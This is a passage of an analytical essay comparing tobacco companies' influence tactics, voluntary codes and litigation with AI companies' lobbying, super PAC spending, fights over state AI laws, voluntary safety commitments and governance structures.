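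An internal INFOTAB paper suggested that the International Tobacco Growers' Association could "front" for the companies' lobbying in poorer countries. Many tobacco farmers had good reason to fear for their income, but the cigarette companies funded the association and guided much of its work.

In 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, the head of the World Health Organization, asked a committee of outside experts to search newly released tobacco company documents for evidence of interference with WHO. Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss health official, led the inquiry, which reported in 2000. It found that the companies had secretly paid consultants, worked through supposedly independent groups and tried to turn other United Nations agencies against WHO's tobacco programme. It called the effort "elaborate, well financed, sophisticated and usually invisible".

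The tobacco industry targeted a European study of second-hand smoke by WHO's cancer research agency. The study cost perhaps $1.5 million to $3 million over ten years, while Philip Morris budgeted $2 million for its response in 1994 alone. The 1998 results showed a 16% higher risk of lung cancer among people married to smokers, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Some British newspapers reported that passive smoking did not cause cancer. The findings of a WHO inquiry into the industry's tactics influenced Article 5.3 of WHO's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

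### Counting capture in AI policy

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in news coverage of AI. They listed 27 mechanisms, based partly on research into tobacco, oil and drug companies, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common mechanisms involved either shaping public debate or breaking and stretching existing laws. The most common argument, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

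The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection that team members had built specifically on regulation and capture, and the other 75 from a more systematic search of Reuters coverage of three AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first sample but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The Reuters sample is fairer, but it can't show how common lobbying is, because most lobbying never makes the news.

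Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed their answers and settled on a joint one. This is a reasonable way to handle difficult judgements, but another pair of readers might well have settled on different answers. Readers could disagree about some of the categories. "Playing victim", for example, covers companies' public complaints about unfair rules, and such complaints are sometimes justified.

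The study also does not measure how far capture has occurred, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, and a company can lobby hard without succeeding. The University of Edinburgh's press release, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, opens by claiming that AI companies use similar techniques to Big Tobacco. The claim is true at this level of generality, but it would be true of most large industries. The release also describes all 100 articles as coverage of the summits and the EU negotiations, but only 75 were chosen on that basis.

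*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific idea, that companies gain control by supplying regulators with more technical information than anyone else can. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against capture through public comments alone. The study did not examine private meetings or what regulators did with the comments.

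### Lobbying and election money

American companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying. According to the filings added up in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech company.

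The older companies still tend to spend more on lobbying than the newer ones. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, but Anthropic had nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI had nearly doubled it. These figures come from the *Financial Times*, as reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) puts first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

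Much larger sums went into the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on election spending, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors (*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports a count of $79 million spent by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

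The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions to a related non-profit on the condition that the money not go to elections.

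The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the state's main AI safety law, who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the race accounted for 42% of the networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of how voters view regulation.

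Both networks did poorly in November. Most of the Republicans they supported in close races lost, including a Senate candidate in South Carolina on whom groups linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may still influence legislators who saw what happened to Bores and do not want to be targeted next. The cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves had taken that approach. Bores himself, however, said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

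Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The allegation is unproven but worth following, because hidden payments made the *True* article deceptive.

Technology companies have also used less visible groups. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported on American Edge, an advocacy group that campaigned against new competition laws with millions of dollars from Facebook's parent company. Its advertisements presented the issue as one of national security and small business.

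### The fight over state AI laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that did not. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Some objections were serious, such as the worry that companies could no longer release models for anyone to download and modify. Others were misleading. The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but the bill's perjury clause covered false statements to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it targeted large models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

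A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on transparency. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Opponents of state AI laws had meanwhile turned to the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as "banning state-level AI regulations", but a president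 needs Congress or the courts to override a state law.

Two drafts in 2026 offered federal rules in return for pre-empting state laws. One was a House draft from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* sets out its main terms, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

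| | National rule | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette labelling law, 1965 | A mild warning on packs | Other state and local pack warnings, and warnings in advertisements until 1969 |
| House AI provision, 2025 (rejected) | None | Most state AI laws, for ten years |
| House AI draft, June 2026 | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks | State laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years |
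| Senate AI draft, September 2026 | A duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models | State AI laws |

The 2025 provision was worse than the cigarette law in one respect, because it offered the public nothing in return. The Senate draft is much harder to compare with tobacco pre-emption, because its power to block a model goes further than anything in California's or New York's laws. Whether pre-emption weakens protection depends on what the national rule requires and whether anyone enforces it.

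AI developers also have a better argument for uniform rules than cigarette companies had. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state law on training can affect people in every state, whereas a town's ban on smoking in restaurants did not change how Philip Morris made cigarettes for other towns. Developers also face many proposed laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count of 1,000 AI-related bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025, though most bills never become law. The argument is weaker for laws on how people use AI, such as rules for chatbots that talk to children, because a company can change a product's settings by state much more easily than it can retrain a model.

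### Is the playbook just politics?

Public health researchers often accuse other industries of following the tobacco "playbook". In *The Corporate Playbook*, Snowdon (2025) replies that most of what they describe is ordinary political activity. His argument is a good one, even though he works for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank that has taken money from tobacco companies.

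A 2014 study sorted the tobacco industry's political tactics into six groups: supplying information, building coalitions, dividing opponents, proposing alternative policies, legal action and financial incentives. Snowdon finds at least five of the six in accounts that staff of the anti-smoking group ASH wrote of the campaign for England's 2007 smoking ban. ASH commissioned research, lobbied ministers, built a coalition, set out to split pubs and restaurants from the tobacco industry, and used the threat of lawsuits by employees.

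He also points out that this research lacks a control group. He cites a review that lists 35 papers on the tactics of "unhealthy" industries, none of which compared them with a harmless industry. Researchers who looked at makers of medicines and baby formula found much the same methods. The tactics also don't predict who will win, since companies use them in losing campaigns too. The AI super PACs' poor results in 2026 support this last point.

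His comparison fails for front groups. His table matches industry tactics with those of health campaigners, and it pairs an entry that includes "creating front groups" with "mobilising coalition and potential supporters". ASH had drafted the strategy that its allies all followed, which outsiders may not have known. But those allies included trade unions and doctors' organisations, such as the Royal College of Physicians, that existed for other reasons and campaigned under their own names.

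Snowdon himself says the tobacco scandal was that companies suppressed evidence and hid what they knew, not their lawsuits, public events or arguments for free choice. A useful test of a political method is therefore whether it would still have worked if everyone had known who was paying and what the company privately believed. Lobbying for the 1965 law partly passes, because legislators knew whose interests it served but not what company scientists had concluded about cancer. State pre-emption also mostly passes, because the companies won it through their strength in state legislatures. The *True* article, Proposition 188 and INFOTAB's use of farmers all fail the test.

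Most known AI lobbying is done openly. Companies report their spending, the largest super PAC donors are public, and Leading the Future says plainly that it wants federal rules to replace state ones. A voter's objection to two investors putting $50 million into elections is an objection to American campaign finance law, and it applies equally to donors who want strict regulation. Y Combinator's warning about jail is harder to defend, though anyone could check it against the text of the bill. American Edge more closely resembles the tobacco industry's conduct, since its message depended on seeming to come from someone other than Facebook. As with research funding, though, outsiders can judge only what has come to light.

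### Companies that ask for regulation

Unlike the cigarette companies at Shockerwick House, AI companies have not agreed on a common position. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and pays groups that campaign for regulation, while OpenAI's president helps fund a network on the other side. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, large companies support rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot.

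If a law costs every developer $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for a start-up with $10 million. Dickinson adds that regulators depend on the leading companies for expertise, so these companies can present their own practices as the natural standard. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators passed in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot measure. Lobbyists softened the wording, and large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

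Dickinson concludes that the real choice is between the status quo and whatever law Google might want. His own example doesn't support this, because he accepts that the privacy law meaningfully expanded people's rights and encouraged other places to consider similar laws. His argument also fits SB 53 poorly, because that law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic but not start-ups. The law could still suit Anthropic, which was already publishing safety plans and would lose little if its largest competitors had to do the same.

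In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes, and Philip Morris supported the bill. Rival companies called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it harder for them to challenge the leading brand. Leading health groups also supported the bill because it could reduce smoking even if it protected Philip Morris's market share.

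The changes a company requests to a bill are better evidence of its aims than its general support for regulation. During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic asked California to drop a proposed new regulator and to penalise developers only after harm had occurred or was imminent. The bill's author accepted some of these requests, and Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic supported more regulation than OpenAI or Meta wanted, but less than the original bill contained.

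## Voluntary promises and company structure

Companies that want to avoid a law often promise to regulate themselves. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law directly enforces, so the company will usually keep it only if breaking it would cost more than keeping it, or if its leaders are willing to lose money. Tobacco companies made such promises for decades, beginning with the Frank Statement. AI developers have made many since 2023, and two of the largest also have legal structures that, at least in theory, let someone other than shareholders put other goals ahead of profit.

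### A promise that paid

In the early 1950s, cigarette brands competed by claiming to be safer than one another, which reminded smokers of the danger. Sales per person fell by 2.8% in 1953 and 6.1% in 1954. In September 1954 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told manufacturers they would need scientific proof for health claims. It probably couldn't have enforced the requirement without years of litigation, yet within a year almost all cigarette advertising complied.

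An economist at the FTC explained in 1985 why the companies had been so willing to accept a rule against frightening advertisements. Suppose such an advertisement wins a company sales worth 1% of the market but drives away 4% of sales across all brands. A company with 6% of the market loses only 0.24 points from the general fall, so it gains 0.76 points overall. A company with 30% loses 1.2 points and ends up 0.2 points worse off. The two largest companies avoided this advertising, and the four smaller ones used it. With several companies using it at once, only Brown & Williamson sold more cigarettes in 1954 than the year before. Nearly all of the companies stood to gain from a rule that stopped everyone. Sales recovered in 1955.

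### The 1964 advertising code

In spring 1964, when the FTC was planning to require health warnings, nine manufacturers announced a Cigarette Advertising Code, which would have cost them more than their previous promise. Time magazine described the code as a clear attempt to prevent or soften the FTC's controls.

The code's written rules were strict. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis, reprints them in full. Companies had to submit advertisements to an independent administrator, who could reject the advertisements, charge companies up to $100,000 per violation and make violations public. Companies could not advertise in media "directed primarily" to people under 21, give those people free samples, or show smokers who looked younger than 25. They also could not use athletes or present smoking as essential to success or sexual attraction. Robert Meyner, a former governor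 of New Jersey, became the administrator. Senator Maurine Neuberger welcomed the code but pointed out that it did not require a health warning, which was what the FTC wanted most.

Pontius examined cigarette advertising up to 1965 and concluded that the code had not changed its main message. The FTC largely agreed in 1967. Lorillard resigned from the code in March 1966, just after the FTC had decided that tar and nicotine figures in advertisements were desirable, and the trade press expected it to start competing on tar. Meyner opposed the FTC's new position, so Lorillard may have left to print figures that the government by then favoured. Even so, its exit showed that a company could leave when the code restricted what it wanted to do. According to Richards, Tye and Fischer, in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, the industry quietly dismantled the enforcement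 provisions soon after adopting them and left them out of a 1990 revision. It kept citing the code as a reason not to regulate.

The companies also had wide latitude to interpret the word "primarily". In *Written Direct*, Dean Krugman, an advertising scholar who testified for the government in the racketeering case, described how Philip Morris advertised Marlboro in *Rolling Stone* until June 2000. The company had judged the magazine's audience by its subscribers, and it stopped advertising there when it began counting readers aged 12 to 17. Some of Krugman's other examples are weaker. A marketing plan aimed at smokers aged 18 to 34 may not breach a rule about media directed primarily at people under 21, and the companies' expert argued that the rule covered only where advertisements appeared. A 1977 media plan for Kool that targeted young men aged 16 to 25 is much harder to defend.

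The industry offered one concession that looked expensive. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told senators that the companies were ready to stop advertising on television and radio, and the industry asked for protection from antitrust suits if they did so together. *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media* (Sherman, 2021) lists three benefits for the companies: they would save money, their market shares would probably freeze, and broadcasters would run fewer of the anti-smoking advertisements they had to air for free. Congress passed the ban in 1970. Americans smoked 554 billion cigarettes in 1972, 3% more than the year before.

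### Teaching children not to smoke

Cigarette companies also paid for shopkeeper training, school lessons and television advertisements to discourage children from smoking. In 1973, a British American Tobacco official in Hong Kong called a plan to keep cigarette advertisements out of children's viewing hours "a phony way of showing sincerity as we all well know" (quoted in Freeman, Hanley-Jones and Winstanley, 2019, *Industry efforts to discourage smoking?*). *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes documents from 2000, when the Lebanese government was considering an advertising ban. Industry representatives planned to offer youth programmes and concessions in their voluntary code, which they hoped would settle the matter "for many years to come".

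Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign, which ran on American television from 1998 to 2002, told teenagers that they didn't need to smoke to be cool but did not explain why smoking was bad for them. A rival campaign, *truth*, attacked the tobacco companies' conduct. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) analysed 16,327 students who had answered three yearly surveys. Students who remembered seeing *truth* often were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the Philip Morris campaign were more likely to say they would smoke soon, though not significantly more likely to start.

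Teenagers already drawn to smoking may notice such advertisements more, and one of the researchers worked for the foundation that ran *truth*. Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded prevention advertising*, avoided relying on memory by combining television ratings from 75 regions with surveys of 103,172 students. Company advertisements aimed at young people made little difference. Among older students, each extra viewing of an advertisement that urged parents to talk to their children was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. If 20% of students smoked, that would mean a rise to about 22%. Regions differ in many ways, and the researchers could adjust only for those they had measured, so the harm is uncertain. The lack of benefit is better supported, because both studies point to it.

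According to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*, Carolyn Levy, who directed the Philip Morris programmes, testified that they aimed to delay smoking until age 18. Public health campaigns, by contrast, aim to stop people from ever starting. Most smokers had started by 18, so a fully successful programme would have deprived the companies of most of their future customers.

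### The "smoke-free future"

In 2016 Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States, announced that it intended to stop selling cigarettes and move smokers to other nicotine products, chiefly IQOS, which heats tobacco without burning it. The next year it set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation. Journalists alleged that PMI was using it to get around the tobacco treaty's limits on industry influence. Freeman and colleagues describe internal documents in which PMI planned to "divide and conquer" tobacco control researchers. PMI later cut the funding. The foundation ended the arrangement in 2023 after a final grant of $122.5 million, and renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

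PMI's annual results give some idea of how far it has kept its word. It shipped about 847 billion cigarettes in 2015, 629 billion in 2020 and 617 billion in 2024. It had aimed to ship fewer than 550 billion cigarettes and other smoked products in 2025. That would have required a fall of at least 11% in one year, after four years in which the total hardly changed. A 2024 study that Freeman and colleagues summarise found that even this target was unambitious, because PMI would have met it without changing its strategy if the earlier decline had continued.

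Health researchers disagree about whether PMI's plan is good for smokers. Supporters of harm reduction argue that people who can't quit nicotine are better off getting it without smoke. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed PMI to say that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that it reduces disease. PMI also points to Sweden, where alternatives such as oral tobacco are popular and only 5.4% of people smoke. Lehmann, Schürch and Ruggia (*Technovation and Narrative Power*, 2026) reply that the long-term benefits remain contested. They accuse PMI of using conferences and favourable media coverage to spread its message through search engines and AI tools.

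PMI's new products may well be less harmful than cigarettes, and they have changed its business, bringing in about 39% of its revenue in 2024. But selling new products is the profitable part of its promise, and PMI has made much less progress on selling fewer cigarettes, which would cost it money unless every smoker it lost bought something else from it.

### What AI companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting the models' limitations, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Unlike the 1964 tobacco code, the agreement had no administrator and no fines.

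In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no measures and scored the 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. None had published enough to earn the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government. The average for protecting model weights was just 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the company scores it describes.)

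A zero means that a company published no adequate proof, which does not show that it broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies also do little model development. But the average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92% partly because companies that made neither received the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the companies would have done the same things without any promise.

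In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries made more specific commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, stating which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set themselves.

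Compliance was uneven. The evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025, including some that joined the commitments after Seoul. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline, missed a second deadline that it had set itself, and finished the framework in August 2025. That month 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information about it. Google said it was honouring the commitments. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a panel of experts' grades for AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each.

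### Promises weakened in 2025 and 2026

Several developers also rewrote promises that had begun to get in their way.

| | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | A change in the risks created by other developers |
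| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance | Stopping alone would not help if rivals carried on |

OpenAI added the conditions that it would announce any such change and make it only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic replaced its promise with regular risk reports and a weaker promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

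All three explanations cite competition, and the argument has some merit. A developer that stops on its own loses customers and researchers to less careful rivals, and another developer may release the dangerous model anyway. The cigarette companies of 1954 had avoided a similar problem because the FTC's rule applied to all of them. But AI developers knew they had rivals when they made these promises. A promise that holds only until competition makes it hard to keep offers little protection when people most need it.

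The AI companies at least announced the changes, whereas the tobacco companies kept citing a code they had stopped enforcing. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can still change the framework if they publish the new version and justify the change.

Companies sometimes keep promises even when doing so hurts them. In the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill from customers and staff, but it could hardly have counted on a net benefit.

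### Who can overrule profit

That decision depended on the people running Anthropic, who could change their minds or leave. A company's legal structure is supposed to make such choices depend less on individuals.

The mildest version is the public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors can choose safety over profit, but nothing compels them to in a particular case. Shareholders still normally elect and remove them. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Courts have barely tested the duty. A company can also give up the status. xAI, which was a benefit corporation under Nevada law, had done so by May 2024,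 and the public learned of it from CNBC more than a year later.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with an extra layer of governance, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026, based on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The trust elects a majority of the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

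Ordinary shareholders therefore have very little power to demand higher profits, but also little power to correct the founders. The trustees choose their own successors. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. If that is still so, the founders' votes would provide much of that majority. The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it blocking a profitable decision.

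OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but when it used that power in 2023, it could not keep him from returning. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a business that the nonprofit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them with shares they were about to be able to sell, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board never said that it was acting over safety, so the dispute was not clearly one between safety and profit.

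In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business, then dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. That October it completed a restructuring that made the business a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

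The attorneys general also obtained a stronger rule than ordinary benefit corporation law provides. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A foundation committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter can halt a model's release, though no one has publicly reported it doing so over management's objections. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and at the restructuring nearly all of them also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general can go to court if the foundation neglects its mission.

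No cigarette company had a body with both the duty to put health first and the power to do it. Charitable ownership alone did not create such a body. Foundations owned most of Skandinavisk Tobakskompagni, a Danish company that made cigarettes until it sold that business to British American Tobacco in 2008, but their purpose was not to protect smokers.

A trust like Anthropic's could have mattered at Philip Morris in 1984, when managers shut down Victor DeNoble's nicotine laboratory. Trustees could have replaced the directors who allowed the closure, if someone had told them what the laboratory's rat experiments had found. But they could not have made cigarettes safe, and taking their duty seriously might have meant closing the business. An AI developer's overseers will more often face a less drastic choice, such as delaying a model by three months to add safeguards, so the same powers should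 be easier to use. They will still need to learn about problems from people whose pay depends on the launch.

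## Lawsuits and forced disclosure

Smokers began suing American cigarette companies in 1954. Over the next forty years they and their families brought about 800 claims, and the companies paid damages on none of them. Then state governments sued, and within five years the companies had agreed to pay more than $200 billion and open their files. Social media companies began losing major cases in 2026, and AI developers now face a growing number of suits.

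### Why smokers lost for forty years

A smoker who sued had to show that cigarettes had caused the illness and that the company was to blame. In 1960 a federal jury in Miami decided that Lucky Strikes had caused Edwin Green's lung cancer, but that American Tobacco could not have known they would. Two years later a Pittsburgh jury accepted that smoking had caused Otto Pritchard's cancer but decided that he had assumed the risk, meaning that he had knowingly accepted the danger. The two defences are hard to reconcile, but they suited different periods. Companies could plead ignorance about cigarettes they had sold in the 1940s and 1950s, and from 1966 they could point to the warning on every pack as evidence that smokers knew the danger.

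Legal doctrine also helped the tobacco companies. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many judges, wrote that "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful. Under that standard, a smoker could win a lawsuit more easily over a contaminated cigarette than over an ordinary one.

The companies also disputed causation in every case, arguing first that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer and then that something else had caused the smoker's cancer. Their lawyers questioned relatives, friends and employers about the smoker's diet, jobs and family history. The companies refused to settle and appealed when they lost. In 1988 J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer who had defended R. J. Reynolds, wrote that the company had won its cases by "making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money.

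Rose Cipollone's case shows how well this worked. She had smoked since she was 16 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded her husband $400,000 against Liggett because of health claims in its early advertising. It was the first time a jury had awarded damages against a cigarette company over a smoker's death. The jury also held Cipollone 80% responsible for her illness. An appeal court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court let some of the claims continue, but the family dropped the case later that year. By then its lawyers had spent far more than the jury had awarded.

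### What changed in the 1990s

The Brown & Williamson papers that reached the University of California in 1994 came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had secretly copied them at a law firm working for the company. They undermined both of the old defences. The company could hardly plead ignorance when its own scientists had studied the dangers, and it could less easily blame smokers for accepting a risk that it had told them was unproven. In 1996 a Florida jury that had seen some of the papers awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a lung cancer survivor. Brown & Williamson paid him in 2001, after years of appeals.

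The bigger change came in May 1994, when Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the companies for what the state had spent on treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. Because the plaintiff was a state rather than a smoker, the companies could not easily argue that it had assumed the risk. The state could also use statistics to prove causation. The Surgeon General's committee had found that smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. At that ratio, if a state treated 1,080 smokers with lung cancer, about 100 would have developed it anyway and about 980 would not. The state could claim about 91% of the cost of treatment without identifying those 980 patients, whereas a smoker who sued alone had to prove that he or she was one of them.

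Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in August 1994. They concentrated on documents and obtained more than 30 million pages. The companies claimed legal privilege over many of the most sensitive papers. Privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud, and in 1998 the judge ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 documents on that ground. The trial ran from January to May 1998. The companies settled just before the case went to the jury, agreeing to pay the state $6.1 billion and keep the documents open to the public in a Minneapolis depository.

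By then the tobacco companies had settled with Mississippi, Florida and Texas. In 1997 they had also offered $368.5 billion for a national deal that would have limited future lawsuits. That deal needed an act of Congress, and the bill failed in the Senate in June 1998.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

On 23 November 1998 the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that for as long as they sold cigarettes in the United States. The other four states, which had already settled separately, would get a total of about $40 billion.

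The companies gave up billboards, advertisements on public transport, cartoon characters, branded clothing and paid placement in films. They also agreed not to target young people and to limit free samples and sponsorship. They closed the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, put their litigation documents online, and paid for a new anti-smoking foundation, now called Truth Initiative. In return, the states dropped their claims for past and future medical costs, though individual smokers could still sue.

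The companies raised the wholesale price of cigarettes by 45 cents a pack on the day they signed the settlement, so smokers paid much of the $206 billion. The higher price probably discouraged some smoking, which was useful, but it also made the settlement a much lighter punishment for the companies.

The agreement did not require states to spend the money on health. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that from 2000 to 2005 states assigned about 30% of the money to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and 3.5% to tobacco control. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, states expected to collect about $26 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes in the 2024 financial year and spend less than 3% of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit.

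The settlement payments fall when cigarette sales do, which gave states a financial interest in the industry's survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading buyers of light cigarettes and told it to post a $12 billion bond before appealing. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next settlement payment. More than 30 states, which had accused the company of fraud a few years before, then asked the court to reduce the bond.

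The companies stayed very profitable. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, shipped fewer than 70 billion cigarettes in 2024, less than a third of the 1998 figure, but still made nearly $11 billion in operating profit from its smoked products. Addicted customers keep buying when prices rise. The settlement also made it harder for new companies to undercut the old ones, because states passed laws requiring firms outside it to put aside similar sums.

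### Judge Kessler's judgment

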